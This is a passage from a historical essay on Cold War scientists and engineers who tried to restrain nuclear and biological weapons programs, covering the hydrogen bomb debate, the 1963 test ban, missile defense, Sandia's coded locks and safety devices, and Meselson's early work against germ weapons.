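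Several people who studied the decision later thought that the committee had been right about the policy too. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, reached that conclusion in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). The Soviet Union did not test a true hydrogen bomb until late 1955, three years after the United States did, and the American stockpile of large fission bombs would have protected the country if it had waited. But Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. If so, the majority's example would have persuaded nobody in Moscow, though the United States might still have lost little by waiting.

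The committee could have made its advice harder for Truman to reject. Bethe later described its report as a prayer for a solution, not an answer, and suggested a middle course in which Los Alamos would do more theoretical work but build no major hardware until the government had thought the matter through. Since the existing design did not work, this would hardly have set the program back. Instead, just after the United States had lost its atomic monopoly, the majority asked Truman to give up the hydrogen bomb forever without any commitment from the Soviet Union.

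### Bethe changes course

Bethe led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. In October 1949 Teller asked him to come back full time, and the two went to see Oppenheimer in Princeton. Oppenheimer showed them a letter in which Conant flatly opposed the hydrogen bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1982)*, Bethe said he could not tell what Oppenheimer himself thought and decided on his own to stay out. When the advisory committee called him in to discuss whether the bomb was feasible, he volunteered the opinion that nobody should build it.

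Two weeks after Truman's announcement, Bethe wrote to Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission that the hydrogen bomb was morally wrong and unwise for national security. His main point, quoted in *Bethe argues against the MIKE test (1952)* (Wellerstein, 2012), was "I can not in good conscience work on this weapon", but he was working on it by that summer.

Bethe gave his reasons in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, which he wrote in 1954 and published in 1982 after the government declassified it. He had hoped to prove that nobody could make a hydrogen bomb, which would have made both countries safer, and Ulam's results encouraged that hope. Then, between January and May 1951, Teller and Ulam found a different design, which Bethe thought as surprising as the discovery of fission. In June he endorsed it at a meeting of the advisory committee in Princeton. (In the article he remembered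 Teller giving the main presentation, but in the interview, recorded the same year, he remembered giving it himself.) He returned to Los Alamos in early 1952, when the first test device, called Mike, had run into serious theoretical difficulties, which his colleagues there solved.

"Once one is engaged in a race," he explained, "one clearly must endeavor to win it."

Bethe's February letter gives his reasons for refusing, so the test for absorption can be applied. His argument about the race does poorly on it, because Truman had already started the race when Bethe wrote the letter, and Bethe told Dean that the announcement had not changed his mind. The Korean War began after the letter, in June 1950, and historians often mention it, but Bethe's 1954 account rests on the hope of proving the bomb impossible. The obvious weakness of this plan for reform from inside was that anyone skilled enough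 to show that a bomb cannot work would be very useful to the people building it if someone found a way.

The 1951 design was much better evidence that a hydrogen bomb could be built. It meant that the Soviets could almost certainly build one too, so abstaining looked less wise than before. The design did not address Bethe's other objection, that the weapon was morally wrong, and if anything a working bomb made that objection stronger.

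His surroundings may have had some influence. When he visited Los Alamos around April 1950 and defended the advisory committee, almost everyone was hostile, but the laboratory's leaders urged him to keep coming. He worked for the program without adopting their enthusiasm. In 1954 he still called the hydrogen bomb a calamity and still thought that the United States should first have explored an agreement with the Soviet Union. If the program absorbed him, it affected his conduct more than his opinion of the weapon.

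By September 1952, Bethe had moved from opposing the hydrogen bomb to asking for a short postponement of its first test. The laboratory planned to test the device, Mike, on November 1, three days before the presidential election. In a letter to Dean, Bethe asked him to wait, ideally until November 15, because politicians might use the test to persuade the public that the country was now invincible. He also worried that careless remarks would frighten Western Europeans. He estimated that a delay of two weeks to a month would have almost no effect on the program. The commission tested the device on November 1 as planned.

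### Oppenheimer accepts the bomb

Oppenheimer's opposition was less consistent from the start. Before the October meeting he wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon" but dangerous to rely on it to save the country and the peace. Then he signed the annex saying that nobody should ever produce it. At the Princeton meeting in 1951 he warmly supported the new design, and his committee allocated more money for it than Los Alamos had recommended. He later said that the 1951 program was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and that the committee would never have opposed the bomb if this program had been proposed in 1949.

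That claim is hard to reconcile with what the committee wrote in 1949. The majority objected mainly that the bomb's destructive power had no limit, and a working design made that objection stronger. The committee had already judged success more likely than not. The new evidence answered one of its secondary arguments, that perhaps neither country could build the bomb, but not the main one. This looks more like absorption than anything in Bethe's case.

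The verdict is less certain because Truman had settled the policy in the meantime, and an adviser can reasonably help carry out a decision he opposed. The explanation also comes from testimony Oppenheimer gave in 1954, when the government was questioning his loyalty partly because he had opposed the bomb, so he had a strong reason to make his objections sound technical. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he told the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified or permanent. Robb reminded him of the majority annex, and Oppenheimer conceded that the majority had opposed the program itself and not just a crash effort.

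Bethe treated the rapid agreement of everyone at Princeton as proof that the new design was convincing, and technically it was. But because of secrecy, only people already close to the program could examine it, so nobody can check whether independent outsiders would have changed their minds about building the bomb.

### The hearing of 1954

The government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. The charges dealt mainly with his old Communist associations and his false statements about them, but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case the following spring. As Breaking Energy recounts, the board found him loyal and discreet but ruled two to one that he was a security risk. In late June the commission, now chaired by Strauss, voted four to one to take away his clearance. The Department of Energy vacated that decision in December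 2022.

Advisers could learn from the hearing that the government might use their confidential advice against them. Robb questioned Oppenheimer line by line about the 1949 report, and about a letter in which Seaborg had been unwilling to oppose the weapon without very good arguments. Oppenheimer had supported the bomb for three years by then, but this did not protect him. According to a 1954 newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, the council of the American Physical Society warned that an adviser who feared such treatment might offer advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". At Argonne National Laboratory, 214 scientists wrote to the commission about the case.

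The most eminent advisers did not become noticeably more cautious about dissenting. Bethe testified for Oppenheimer and was chairing a secret government panel four years later. In the same period, other scientists were telling a president that his generals were wrong. Younger people with less standing may have become more cautious, but there would be little record of those who decided to keep quiet or never to advise the government.

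### Scientists in the White House

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower responded by moving a little-used group of scientific advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). James Killian, the president of MIT, became its chairman and Eisenhower's full-time science adviser. PSAC reported to the president, whereas the 1949 committee had reported to the commission. *Advice and Dissent*, by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, describes PSAC's main function as checking the sometimes self-serving recommendations that government agencies sent to the White House.

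The change mattered most on nuclear testing. Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, leaned toward a ban, but the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission opposed one, with support from Teller and Ernest Lawrence. Each side's case depended on whether the United States could catch the Soviets cheating, a technical question that few people could answer.

In January 1958 Eisenhower ordered a study by a group that Bethe chaired, and it reported to the National Security Council in March. The existing American network could reliably detect and identify explosions of ten kilotons or more at the surface or in the air over the Soviet Union and China. (The Hiroshima bomb yielded about fifteen.) Underground tests were much harder because they could be mistaken for earthquakes. A network of stations could identify as earthquakes about 88 percent of the roughly 2,500 shocks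 above a certain size that occurred in the two countries each year. The remaining 300 or so might be bombs, and checking them might require sending a team to drill for radioactive samples. The group wanted about 70 stations inside the two countries, immediate access for inspectors to suspicious sites, and some rights to fly overhead.

Bethe's group could not agree on whether a ban would be a net military advantage to the United States. PSAC, meeting at an air base in Puerto Rico in April, decided that it would be, because a halt would preserve the American technical lead for at least several years. The committee advised seeking one as soon as the current tests were over. A cautious president could use this advice because it appealed to the national interest and the detection study showed what the country would have to ask for in return.

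Political pressure also favored a halt to testing. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt on March 31, just after finishing a large series of tests. In a letter from the State Department, Dulles described an April 26 meeting at which advisers agreed that the United States needed concrete actions to show its devotion to peace, and that testing was the key. Dulles was thinking about world opinion, a concern that didn't depend on seismologists' advice.

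Experts from both sides met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. James Fisk of PSAC led the American team, which also included Lawrence, an opponent of a test ban. The experts agreed that a system for detecting tests was workable. On August 22, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year once negotiations began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test from late 1958 until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. Among the five outcomes, this counts as a delay, one of almost three years, and PSAC visibly contributed to it. The governments did not reach a treaty in that time.

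New evidence had weakened the scientists' case. Seismic records from American underground tests in the fall of 1958 showed that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about identifying such explosions, and PSAC issued a public statement on the data in January 1959. PSAC wanted a test ban and the finding helped the ban's opponents, so publishing it is good evidence of PSAC's independence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation then calculated that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavity. Barth (1998) found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that when American and Soviet scientists met again, they disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and how to interpret data. Both sides had access to the same measurements, but each tended toward the interpretation that suited its government.

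### The treaty of 1963

The negotiations stalled over inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, often said that three a year would be enough and that more would amount to spying. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy administration officials could not agree among themselves on how many were necessary. Seismologists could not determine how much risk of cheating a senator would accept.

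Kennedy and Khrushchev got around the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. Kennedy called for a treaty in a speech on June 10, 1963, and promised not to test in the atmosphere if others did not. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev rejected inspections on July 2 but said that a ban on tests in the air, under water and in space was feasible because it did not need them. The diplomat Averell Harriman reached an agreement in Moscow on July 25 after twelve days of talks. Kennedy also faced opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. In a White House recording from July 9, described by the Acronym Institute (2007), he discusses it with their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor.

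The scientists supplied the treaty's distinction between tests that instruments could detect from a distance, which it banned, and tests that Bethe's group had found hard to identify, which it permitted. They also ended the near-monopoly on technical advice that opponents of a ban had held before 1957. That may have been their greater contribution, because someone else could probably have told Kennedy that atmospheric tests were easy to detect. Politicians wanted an agreement, public fear of fallout gave them a reason to hurry, and Khrushchev's change of position made it possible.

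The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 fell short of the complete ban Eisenhower's scientists had hoped for, but it was a real safeguard that neither superpower could drop quietly. It greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow the development of weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, argues that it helped the arms race along by making underground tests routine. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, agrees that it hardly limited the superpowers but credits it with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive.

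### Missile defense and the end of the committee

Private advice against missile defense worked for a decade. PSAC persuaded Eisenhower not to deploy an antiballistic missile system, which would have used nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. Kennedy had campaigned for deployment, but his science advisers quickly changed his mind by arguing that the Soviets could use multiple warheads or decoys to defeat any system.

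*Advice and Dissent* (1974) describes how that influence ended. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs, leading senators and Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, were demanding deployment. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to see Lyndon Johnson. All except the serving research director, John Foster, advised against deployment. Johnson was not persuaded, even though the group had about as much access, expertise and agreement as advisers could hope for.

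That September McNamara announced a "light" system aimed at China, which Primack and von Hippel think was really meant to protect Johnson from Republicans. McNamara said that the same scientists unanimously opposed a heavy system against the Soviet Union, but did not mention that nearly all of them had opposed the light one too. He could thus use their advice to legitimize the light system without needing them to keep quiet.

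Some of them then argued publicly against missile defense. In March 1968 Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had served on PSAC, explained their objections in *Scientific American*. In space, where there is no air to slow a light object, a cheap balloon and a heavy warhead travel together, so a defender cannot easily tell them apart. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere can also blind the defender's radar. An attacker could therefore get through a defense for much less money than it cost. Bethe, York, Killian and other former advisers repeated the technical and strategic objections to a Senate subcommittee in March 1969.

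Nixon, now president, announced his own version, Safeguard, that month. When Senator J. William Fulbright challenged Defense Secretary Melvin Laird to name independent scientists who supported it, Laird sent a list. The subcommittee invited four of them. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified", and the other three supported the system without trying to rebut the technical case against it. Foster told senators that an outside panel's report had found the equipment fit for its purpose. Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, objected that Foster was crediting the panel with recommendations it had not made.

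The Senate approved Safeguard in August 1969 on a tied vote. But in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two sites, and the Americans completed only one. In the 1982 interview, Bethe said missile defense was the only important weapon the United States had not built. Safeguard's fate comes close to the first of the five outcomes, a program that stops. The physicists gave senators a respectable reason to vote no, and it is hard to see who else could have. They had help from suburban residents who did not want nuclear missiles near their homes, from concern about the cost, and from a president who wanted a treaty with Moscow. Bethe, York and Killian had also gone to the public with what they learned as insiders, so the success came only partly from working inside the government.

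Garwin also led a panel for Nixon on the supersonic transport, a proposed passenger jet. Nixon's science adviser was Lee DuBridge, who had signed the majority annex in 1949. In April 1970 DuBridge told a congressman that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the panel's report was "highly critical", and that the White House would not release it. Primack and von Hippel conclude that he meant to mislead. Garwin then opposed the aircraft in public.

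Nixon abolished PSAC in early 1973 and gave some of its duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation. Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, writes that the public challenges over missile defense and the supersonic transport were certainly an immediate reason for the abolition. The advisers' most effective dissent thus helped to remove later scientists from the White House. By then the committee was no longer much of a check, since Johnson had been able to ignore it in 1967 and officials had felt free to misreport its views.

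### Why the advisers lost in 1949 and won in 1963

Better ideas do not explain the difference, because Fermi and Rabi had already proposed a mutual pledge that could be monitored with distant instruments, roughly what Kennedy and Khrushchev later agreed to. Bethe still thought the idea sound in 1954. Direct access to the president was not enough either, as the meeting with Johnson showed.

The presidents' wishes mattered more. Eisenhower and Kennedy wanted an agreement before the scientists showed them how to get one, and a large part of the public wanted it too. In 1949 the debate was largely secret, the Soviets had tested their first atomic bomb only two months earlier, and the advisers had to persuade the government to want restraint as well as show how to achieve it. The General Advisory Committee also asked the government to give up its most powerful weapon, while the treaty allowed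 the laboratories to go on designing and testing such weapons underground.

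## The engineers who made nuclear weapons harder to set off by accident or without authority

While scientists in Washington argued about which weapons the country should build, some engineers at Sandia, a weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, tried to keep weapons from going off in a plane crash or being set off by someone without orders. Sandia designed most of the parts of a nuclear weapon outside its explosive core, including the electrical system that arms and fires it. These engineers did not want to end the program. Their narrower aim makes their success easier to judge than Bohr's or Szilard's, since one can check whether a weapon has a safety switch.

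### A coded lock

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, where American custodians were supposed to control them until war broke out. That November and December, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected the bases with their scientific adviser, the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew. The journalist Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that Agnew found a single American soldier with a rifle guarding fighter planes in Germany that carried complete nuclear bombs. Agnew asked the soldier whether he would shoot the pilot or the bomb if somebody tried to take off, but nobody had ever told him which to do.

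Agnew already knew of a device that might help. William Stevens, who later ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, tells the story in his history of the laboratory's safety work, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). Many warheads had sensors that kept the firing circuit open until the weapon was in flight. Atomic demolition charges never fly, so the Sandia engineer Don Wilkes designed a switch that responded to a series of electrical pulses from outside. Two of his colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described it to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After the trip, Agnew realized that the switch could also work as a lock, as long as only the right people knew the pulses.

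The result was the permissive action link. In its basic form, it works as follows.

1. A switch inside the weapon's case stays open, so the arming circuit is incomplete.
2. A higher headquarters holds a numerical code and sends it to the unit when it authorizes use of the weapon.
3. The crew connects a control box to the weapon and enters the code.
4. If the code is correct, the switch closes and the crew can arm the weapon in the usual way. Otherwise the switch stays open.

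President Kennedy read the committee's report and stopped sending more weapons to the allies. Three official committees studied the problem in 1961, and some of their studies favored relying on guards alone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, quoted by Schlosser, objected that no single device could increase "both safety and readiness". The services also insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link".

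Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out the options in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He thought the existing lock would probably stop an unstable individual and would deter troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, but it might not make a weapon useless to a foreign power that seized it. The cheapest option, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and allied aircraft on alert. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy chose the most expensive option, which cost $23.4 million and covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those with American forces.

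This was a reform. Congress and the president supplied the authority, but some of the official studies would have required only guards, and Kennedy could act quickly because Sandia had hardware almost ready.

Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code to the lock, and that giving it to the American officer guarding the weapon would restore the readiness, and the weak control, that existed before. Something like this may have happened with the Minuteman missiles based in the United States. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. By his account, one step on the launch checklist was to make sure that nobody had dialed in any digit other than zero. Robert McNamara, who had promoted the locks as defense secretary, told Blair that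 he was outraged. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. The public evidence is Blair's word against the Air Force's. He was there and his account is specific, and the Air Force had an obvious reason to deny it, but that doesn't settle the matter.

The Navy avoided putting the lock on its submarine missiles. In 1990 a crew still needed an order from outside the submarine to launch them, but it did not need a code from outside.

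### Strong links and weak links

Coded locks are not designed to keep a weapon safe in a fire. Stevens explains that Sandia deliberately kept them separate from safety switches because commanders want a lock to release as soon as they have authorized use, while a safety switch should keep its circuit disconnected for as long as is practical.

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion of one of them. According to Stevens, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made that type of bomb safer in such an accident, but the Air Force had not yet installed the kits. He knew of no procedure for checking whether such improvements ever reached the weapons. Crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 scattered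 plutonium. After Thule, the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on alert, and Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set standards requiring that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in any one accident.

At Sandia, a group under Stan Spray burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they would behave. Some insulating materials conducted electricity after they charred, and melted solder could flow back and reconnect a broken circuit. The tests showed that nobody could predict what an older weapon would do in a fire, though they did not show that it would explode.

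By 1972, Sandia had developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety to reduce the risk of accidental detonation. Drell and two other physicists describe it in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990).

- Barriers surround the electrical parts needed for detonation and keep out stray current. The protected space is the exclusion region.
- Power can enter only through two strong links, switches built to stay open in an accident. One closes on a unique signal from the operator, a pattern that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce by chance. The other closes when it senses the motion of a real flight, such as the right trajectory or spin.
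- A weak link, such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to fire, fails at a lower temperature than the strong links do. If a fire is hot enough to destroy the strong links, the weapon is already dead.

Tests gave confidence that one strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one accident in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), which meets Walske's standard.

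The first weapon with the full system, the B61-5 bomb, entered service in 1977, and the Air Force promptly bypassed part of it. F-4 fighters on alert in Europe could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens argued that the loading crew should send it at the last practicable moment on the ground. The Air Force instead turned a bypass switch on the bomb, which left it on peacetime alert without one of its two main protections.

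A crash can still set off the conventional explosive around the plutonium, so the laboratories developed insensitive high explosive, which detonates on impact only at about 1,200 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for the conventional kind. The insensitive kind has about two thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

### Peurifoy's campaign

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973 and read the accident reports, which frightened him. By the end of the year he had decided that the older bombs and missiles carried by aircraft needed urgent attention. His superior, Glenn Fowler, agreed and arranged a briefing for Sandia's senior managers in February 1974. Two vice presidents, Tom Cook and Al Narath, opposed retrofitting the older weapons. They argued that a retrofit would imply Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually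 replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April Fowler and Peurifoy briefed General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, who took no action.

On November 15, 1974, Fowler wrote to Graves. He recommended retiring or retrofitting seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four others with newer designs. In the meantime, he wanted the commission to tell the defense secretary about the risk and to recommend keeping the weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

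Don Cotter, who had once demonstrated Sandia's lock around Washington, was by then the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons. "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe," he replied, according to Schlosser. When Spray showed Cotter and Graves his burned and crushed parts, both men were reportedly furious. Cotter's change of side is only thin evidence of absorption, because supporting a lock for weapons in Europe had never committed him to rebuilding the bomber force's weapons.

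Some of the objections had merit. Schlosser reports an official estimate that retrofitting the two most widely used Air Force bombs would cost $360 million. Officers also had reason to worry about reliability, because in the 1960s a new safety mechanism had jammed so many submarine warheads that the Navy had to replace them all. The Air Force generally accepted safety devices in new weapons, as long as they required no changes to aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money.

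Peurifoy took advantage of this. No new bomb or warhead could enter the stockpile without his approval, and he refused to approve any that lacked the new devices. By the beginning of 1990, 52 percent of the stockpile had enhanced detonation safety. Refusing was probably the most valuable thing he did, and we can fairly easily credit him with the result because he had the power to refuse.

He had no such power over weapons already in service. The government ran a joint safety study in 1975 and 1976, and in 1979 the Pentagon agreed to some retrofits, provided they took no money from new weapons. In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind blew the flames away from the missiles. Roger Batzel, who directed the Livermore laboratory, told senators in 1988 that the result could otherwise have been "worse than Chernobyl".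 Retrofit work on the Mark 28 bomb began in 1984 and stopped a year later for lack of funds. The Sandia engineers kept giving briefings, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard them.

The missile was the SRAM-A. Fowler's letter had covered its warhead, but in 1988 bombers on alert still carried about a thousand of them.

### What finally moved the decision

In 1988 Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a review for the Department of Energy. Moe's panel found that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the government resolved the issues Sandia had raised. Moe briefed officials around Washington, but nothing happened. The following spring Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter of concern to the department, which never replied. Although he had only days left in the job, Welber had softened the draft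 and addressed it to a lower official than his staff proposed, to stay on good terms with the office he reported to. This was an example of Thomson's effectiveness trap.

Senator John Glenn visited Sandia on April 26, 1989, while in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and heard Peurifoy's briefing. Glenn asked whether James Watkins, the new energy secretary, knew about the problem. Watkins did not, so Glenn told him. Moe was then able to brief Watkins, who took the matter to Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Moe wanted Peurifoy there, but Peurifoy's managers at first refused to pay for the trip, and Narath, now Sandia's president, wanted him at a staff meeting.

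Even then, the government first responded with another study. In the spring of 1990, the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress that they were concerned. In May, R. Jeffrey Smith reported in *The Washington Post* that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missiles on alert. Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers in June and made the order permanent in December, sixteen years after Fowler's letter and twenty-two years after Walske set the standard.

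Stevens attributes the result to personal commitment, perseverance, knowledge of how the system worked, luck and a leak to the press. Perseverance alone had not been enough for fourteen years. Then, in 1989 and 1990, a cabinet secretary who would have to answer for an accident learned of the danger, and later the public did too. The Cold War was also ending, so alert bombers mattered less, and the Air Force had fewer of the old weapons left to fix. An order in 1975 would have been a much greater burden on it.

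The campaign was hard on some of the people in it. Stevens writes that Moe's persistence apparently displeased his firm's main customers, the military and its contractors, and that Moe left the firm. Peurifoy noted that he received a poor performance rating in 1989.

Most of this account comes from the campaign's side, since Stevens was part of it and Schlosser interviewed both him and Peurifoy. The best independent check is the report of a panel that the House Armed Services Committee appointed in June 1990. Drell chaired it, and the other members were the physicist Charles Townes and John Foster, the former Pentagon research director whom Drell had contradicted over missile defense. In December the panel reported that the government had neglected serious problems for at least a decade and had no technical reason to delay fixing them. It recommended enhanced detonation safety for every weapon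 and wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said a weapon was safe. New three-dimensional calculations had also shown that some warheads posed a greater risk of accidental detonation than experts had believed. Britain's defense ministry began reviewing its own weapons in light of the panel's findings, according to *HC Deb 19 November 1991 vol 199 cc152-3W* (1991).

The panel had less success with the Navy. In 1983 officials had chosen conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. A safer explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, giving up perhaps a tenth of the missile's range, or accepting a smaller explosion. The panel asked for an urgent review, but the Navy kept the conventional explosive.

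Of the five outcomes, the engineers achieved the second, a safeguard, more clearly than anyone in the earlier cases. The safeguard lasted in new weapons. The engineers also probably got the SRAM-A withdrawn a few years earlier than it would have been otherwise. It is harder to say how many accidents they made less dangerous. No American weapon, old or new, has produced an accidental nuclear explosion. The Pentagon counted 31 serious accidents from 1950 to 1968 and only one in the following decades, but the drop seems to be mainly because bombers stopped flying on alert with nuclear weapons.

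Peurifoy shows little sign of having been absorbed by the program, although his goals had never been far from its own. He held to the position in Fowler's letter for sixteen years, much of that time against his own managers. After he retired, he grew more critical of the program. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) quotes him as saying that the program's managers seemed to think their mission was to "increase the weapon program budget and protect payroll". He told Schlosser that he regretted not having been braver.

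### Whether safer weapons made a large arsenal easier to keep

Critics of this work argue that it removes a reason to get rid of the weapons, and some people make the same argument about safety research at AI companies. The locks are their best example. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to the allies because the Joint Committee thought control over them was too weak. The record of the May 1 *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) shows that he had recently decided to resume, and he ordered the locks five weeks later. This order of events suggests that he did not need to have the locks before he resumed, but the prospect of them surely made the decision easier to defend to Congress.

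Safety later became an argument for new weapons and more tests. The Drell panel took the continued existence of nuclear forces "as given" and asked the laboratories to compete to design safer warheads. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder estimated in his *Report to Congress* (1991) that bringing the remaining stockpile up to modern standards would take 10 to 20 nuclear tests. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from a disarmament organization, argues that such efforts would probably reduce overall safety, given the risks of testing, production and waste. Peurifoy came to share part of this view. In retirement he disputed the claims that managers used to justify spending, including "Safety must be improved."

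But the United States did not need safe weapons to keep a large arsenal. The stockpile peaked at about 31,000 weapons in 1967, a decade before the first bomb with enhanced detonation safety, and had fallen to about 21,000 by 1990. The military would probably not have resisted safety devices for so long if it had thought they helped it keep its arsenal. The engineers had also asked for weapons to be either repaired or retired, and the government retired many of the worst ones. The Los Alamos Study Group itself recommends a smaller arsenal as one of the simplest ways to reduce the remaining risk.

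A harsher version of the objection is that accidents change policy when arguments fail. The Thule crash did more to end airborne alert than years of warnings, and a worse accident might have forced deeper cuts. But it might also have killed many people or looked like the start of an attack. An engineer who left a known fault in a bomb to promote disarmament would risk those outcomes for a political result that nobody could promise.

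## Biological weapons: how the American program ended and the Soviet one was exposed

The United States developed biological weapons for about 25 years, mainly at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the country destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government part-time, often gets the credit for Nixon's decision. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest germ warfare program in the world. Western governments learned the size of that program only after two of its senior scientists left.

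### A summer consultant

In the summer of 1963, Meselson, who was known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself, took a job at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which President Kennedy had recently created. The agency assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, a subject he knew nothing about, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. The Central Intelligence Agency had suspicions about other countries' programs but little hard knowledge. At Fort Detrick, a colonel showed him a tall building with fake windows and said the army made anthrax there because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson told this story at 94 in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*.

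Meselson thought the low cost of biological weapons was the best reason to stop developing them. The United States could afford more nuclear weapons than almost any other country, so it had an advantage as long as destroying a city stayed expensive. By developing a cheap alternative, the army was undermining that advantage.

He set this out more carefully in a paper for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (Meselson, 1969). American nuclear forces could already destroy an enemy's population, so germ weapons added nothing to deterrence, and the United States would lose nothing by promising not to use them first. But a country without nuclear weapons could threaten a large city with germs much more simply and cheaply than with a nuclear bomb. If the new treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, germs would be the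 obvious substitute. Meselson wrote that no such country was thought to have germ weapons yet. He argued that a binding American promise would strengthen the restraints on acquiring them and settle doubts that the work at Fort Detrick had raised abroad.

An official could accept all of this without any moral objection to the weapons. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee had asked Truman to give up something he thought the country needed, whereas Meselson could present the concession he wanted as a gain.

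Even so, little happened for several years. The agency's director suggested that the White House take up the subject, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied that he was too busy. More people read Meselson's papers after the West German defense minister asked for authority to use American chemical weapons stored in Germany, a request that went straight to the cabinet secretaries.

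Meselson also helped organize a petition to President Johnson. According to a press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967), more than 5,000 scientists, including 17 Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time it reached the White House on February 14, 1967. They objected to the American use of tear gas and crop-killing chemicals in Vietnam, and asked for a high-level study and a clear policy of not using gas or germs first, but did not ask the government to close the germ weapons program. They did not get the study. When Nixon announced his decision almost three years later, in the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he noted that the government had carried out no such review in over 15 years.

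### The review of 1969

Meselson and Kissinger had been friends at Harvard. After Nixon chose Kissinger for the White House, the two ran into each other at the Boston airport. By Meselson's account, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and Kissinger told him it had made an impression on Nixon. The Meselson Archive's *1969*, an index of Meselson's letters, lists a January letter in which he declined a position in the new administration, a June letter in which Kissinger thanked him for the book, and a July letter from Kissinger's staff about a proposed paper on the Geneva Protocol.

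On April 30, Meselson briefed senators in a secret session, later published with deletions as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). He was still a consultant to the arms control agency but stressed that he was speaking "purely as a private citizen". He complained that secrecy had shielded the programs from Congress, and the chairman, J. William Fulbright, agreed, admitting how little he knew. Part of the exchange appeared the following January as Meselson's *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*. In it he called a germ attack on a nuclear power "absolutely lunatic" because days would pass before anyone fell ill and the victim's missiles would still work.

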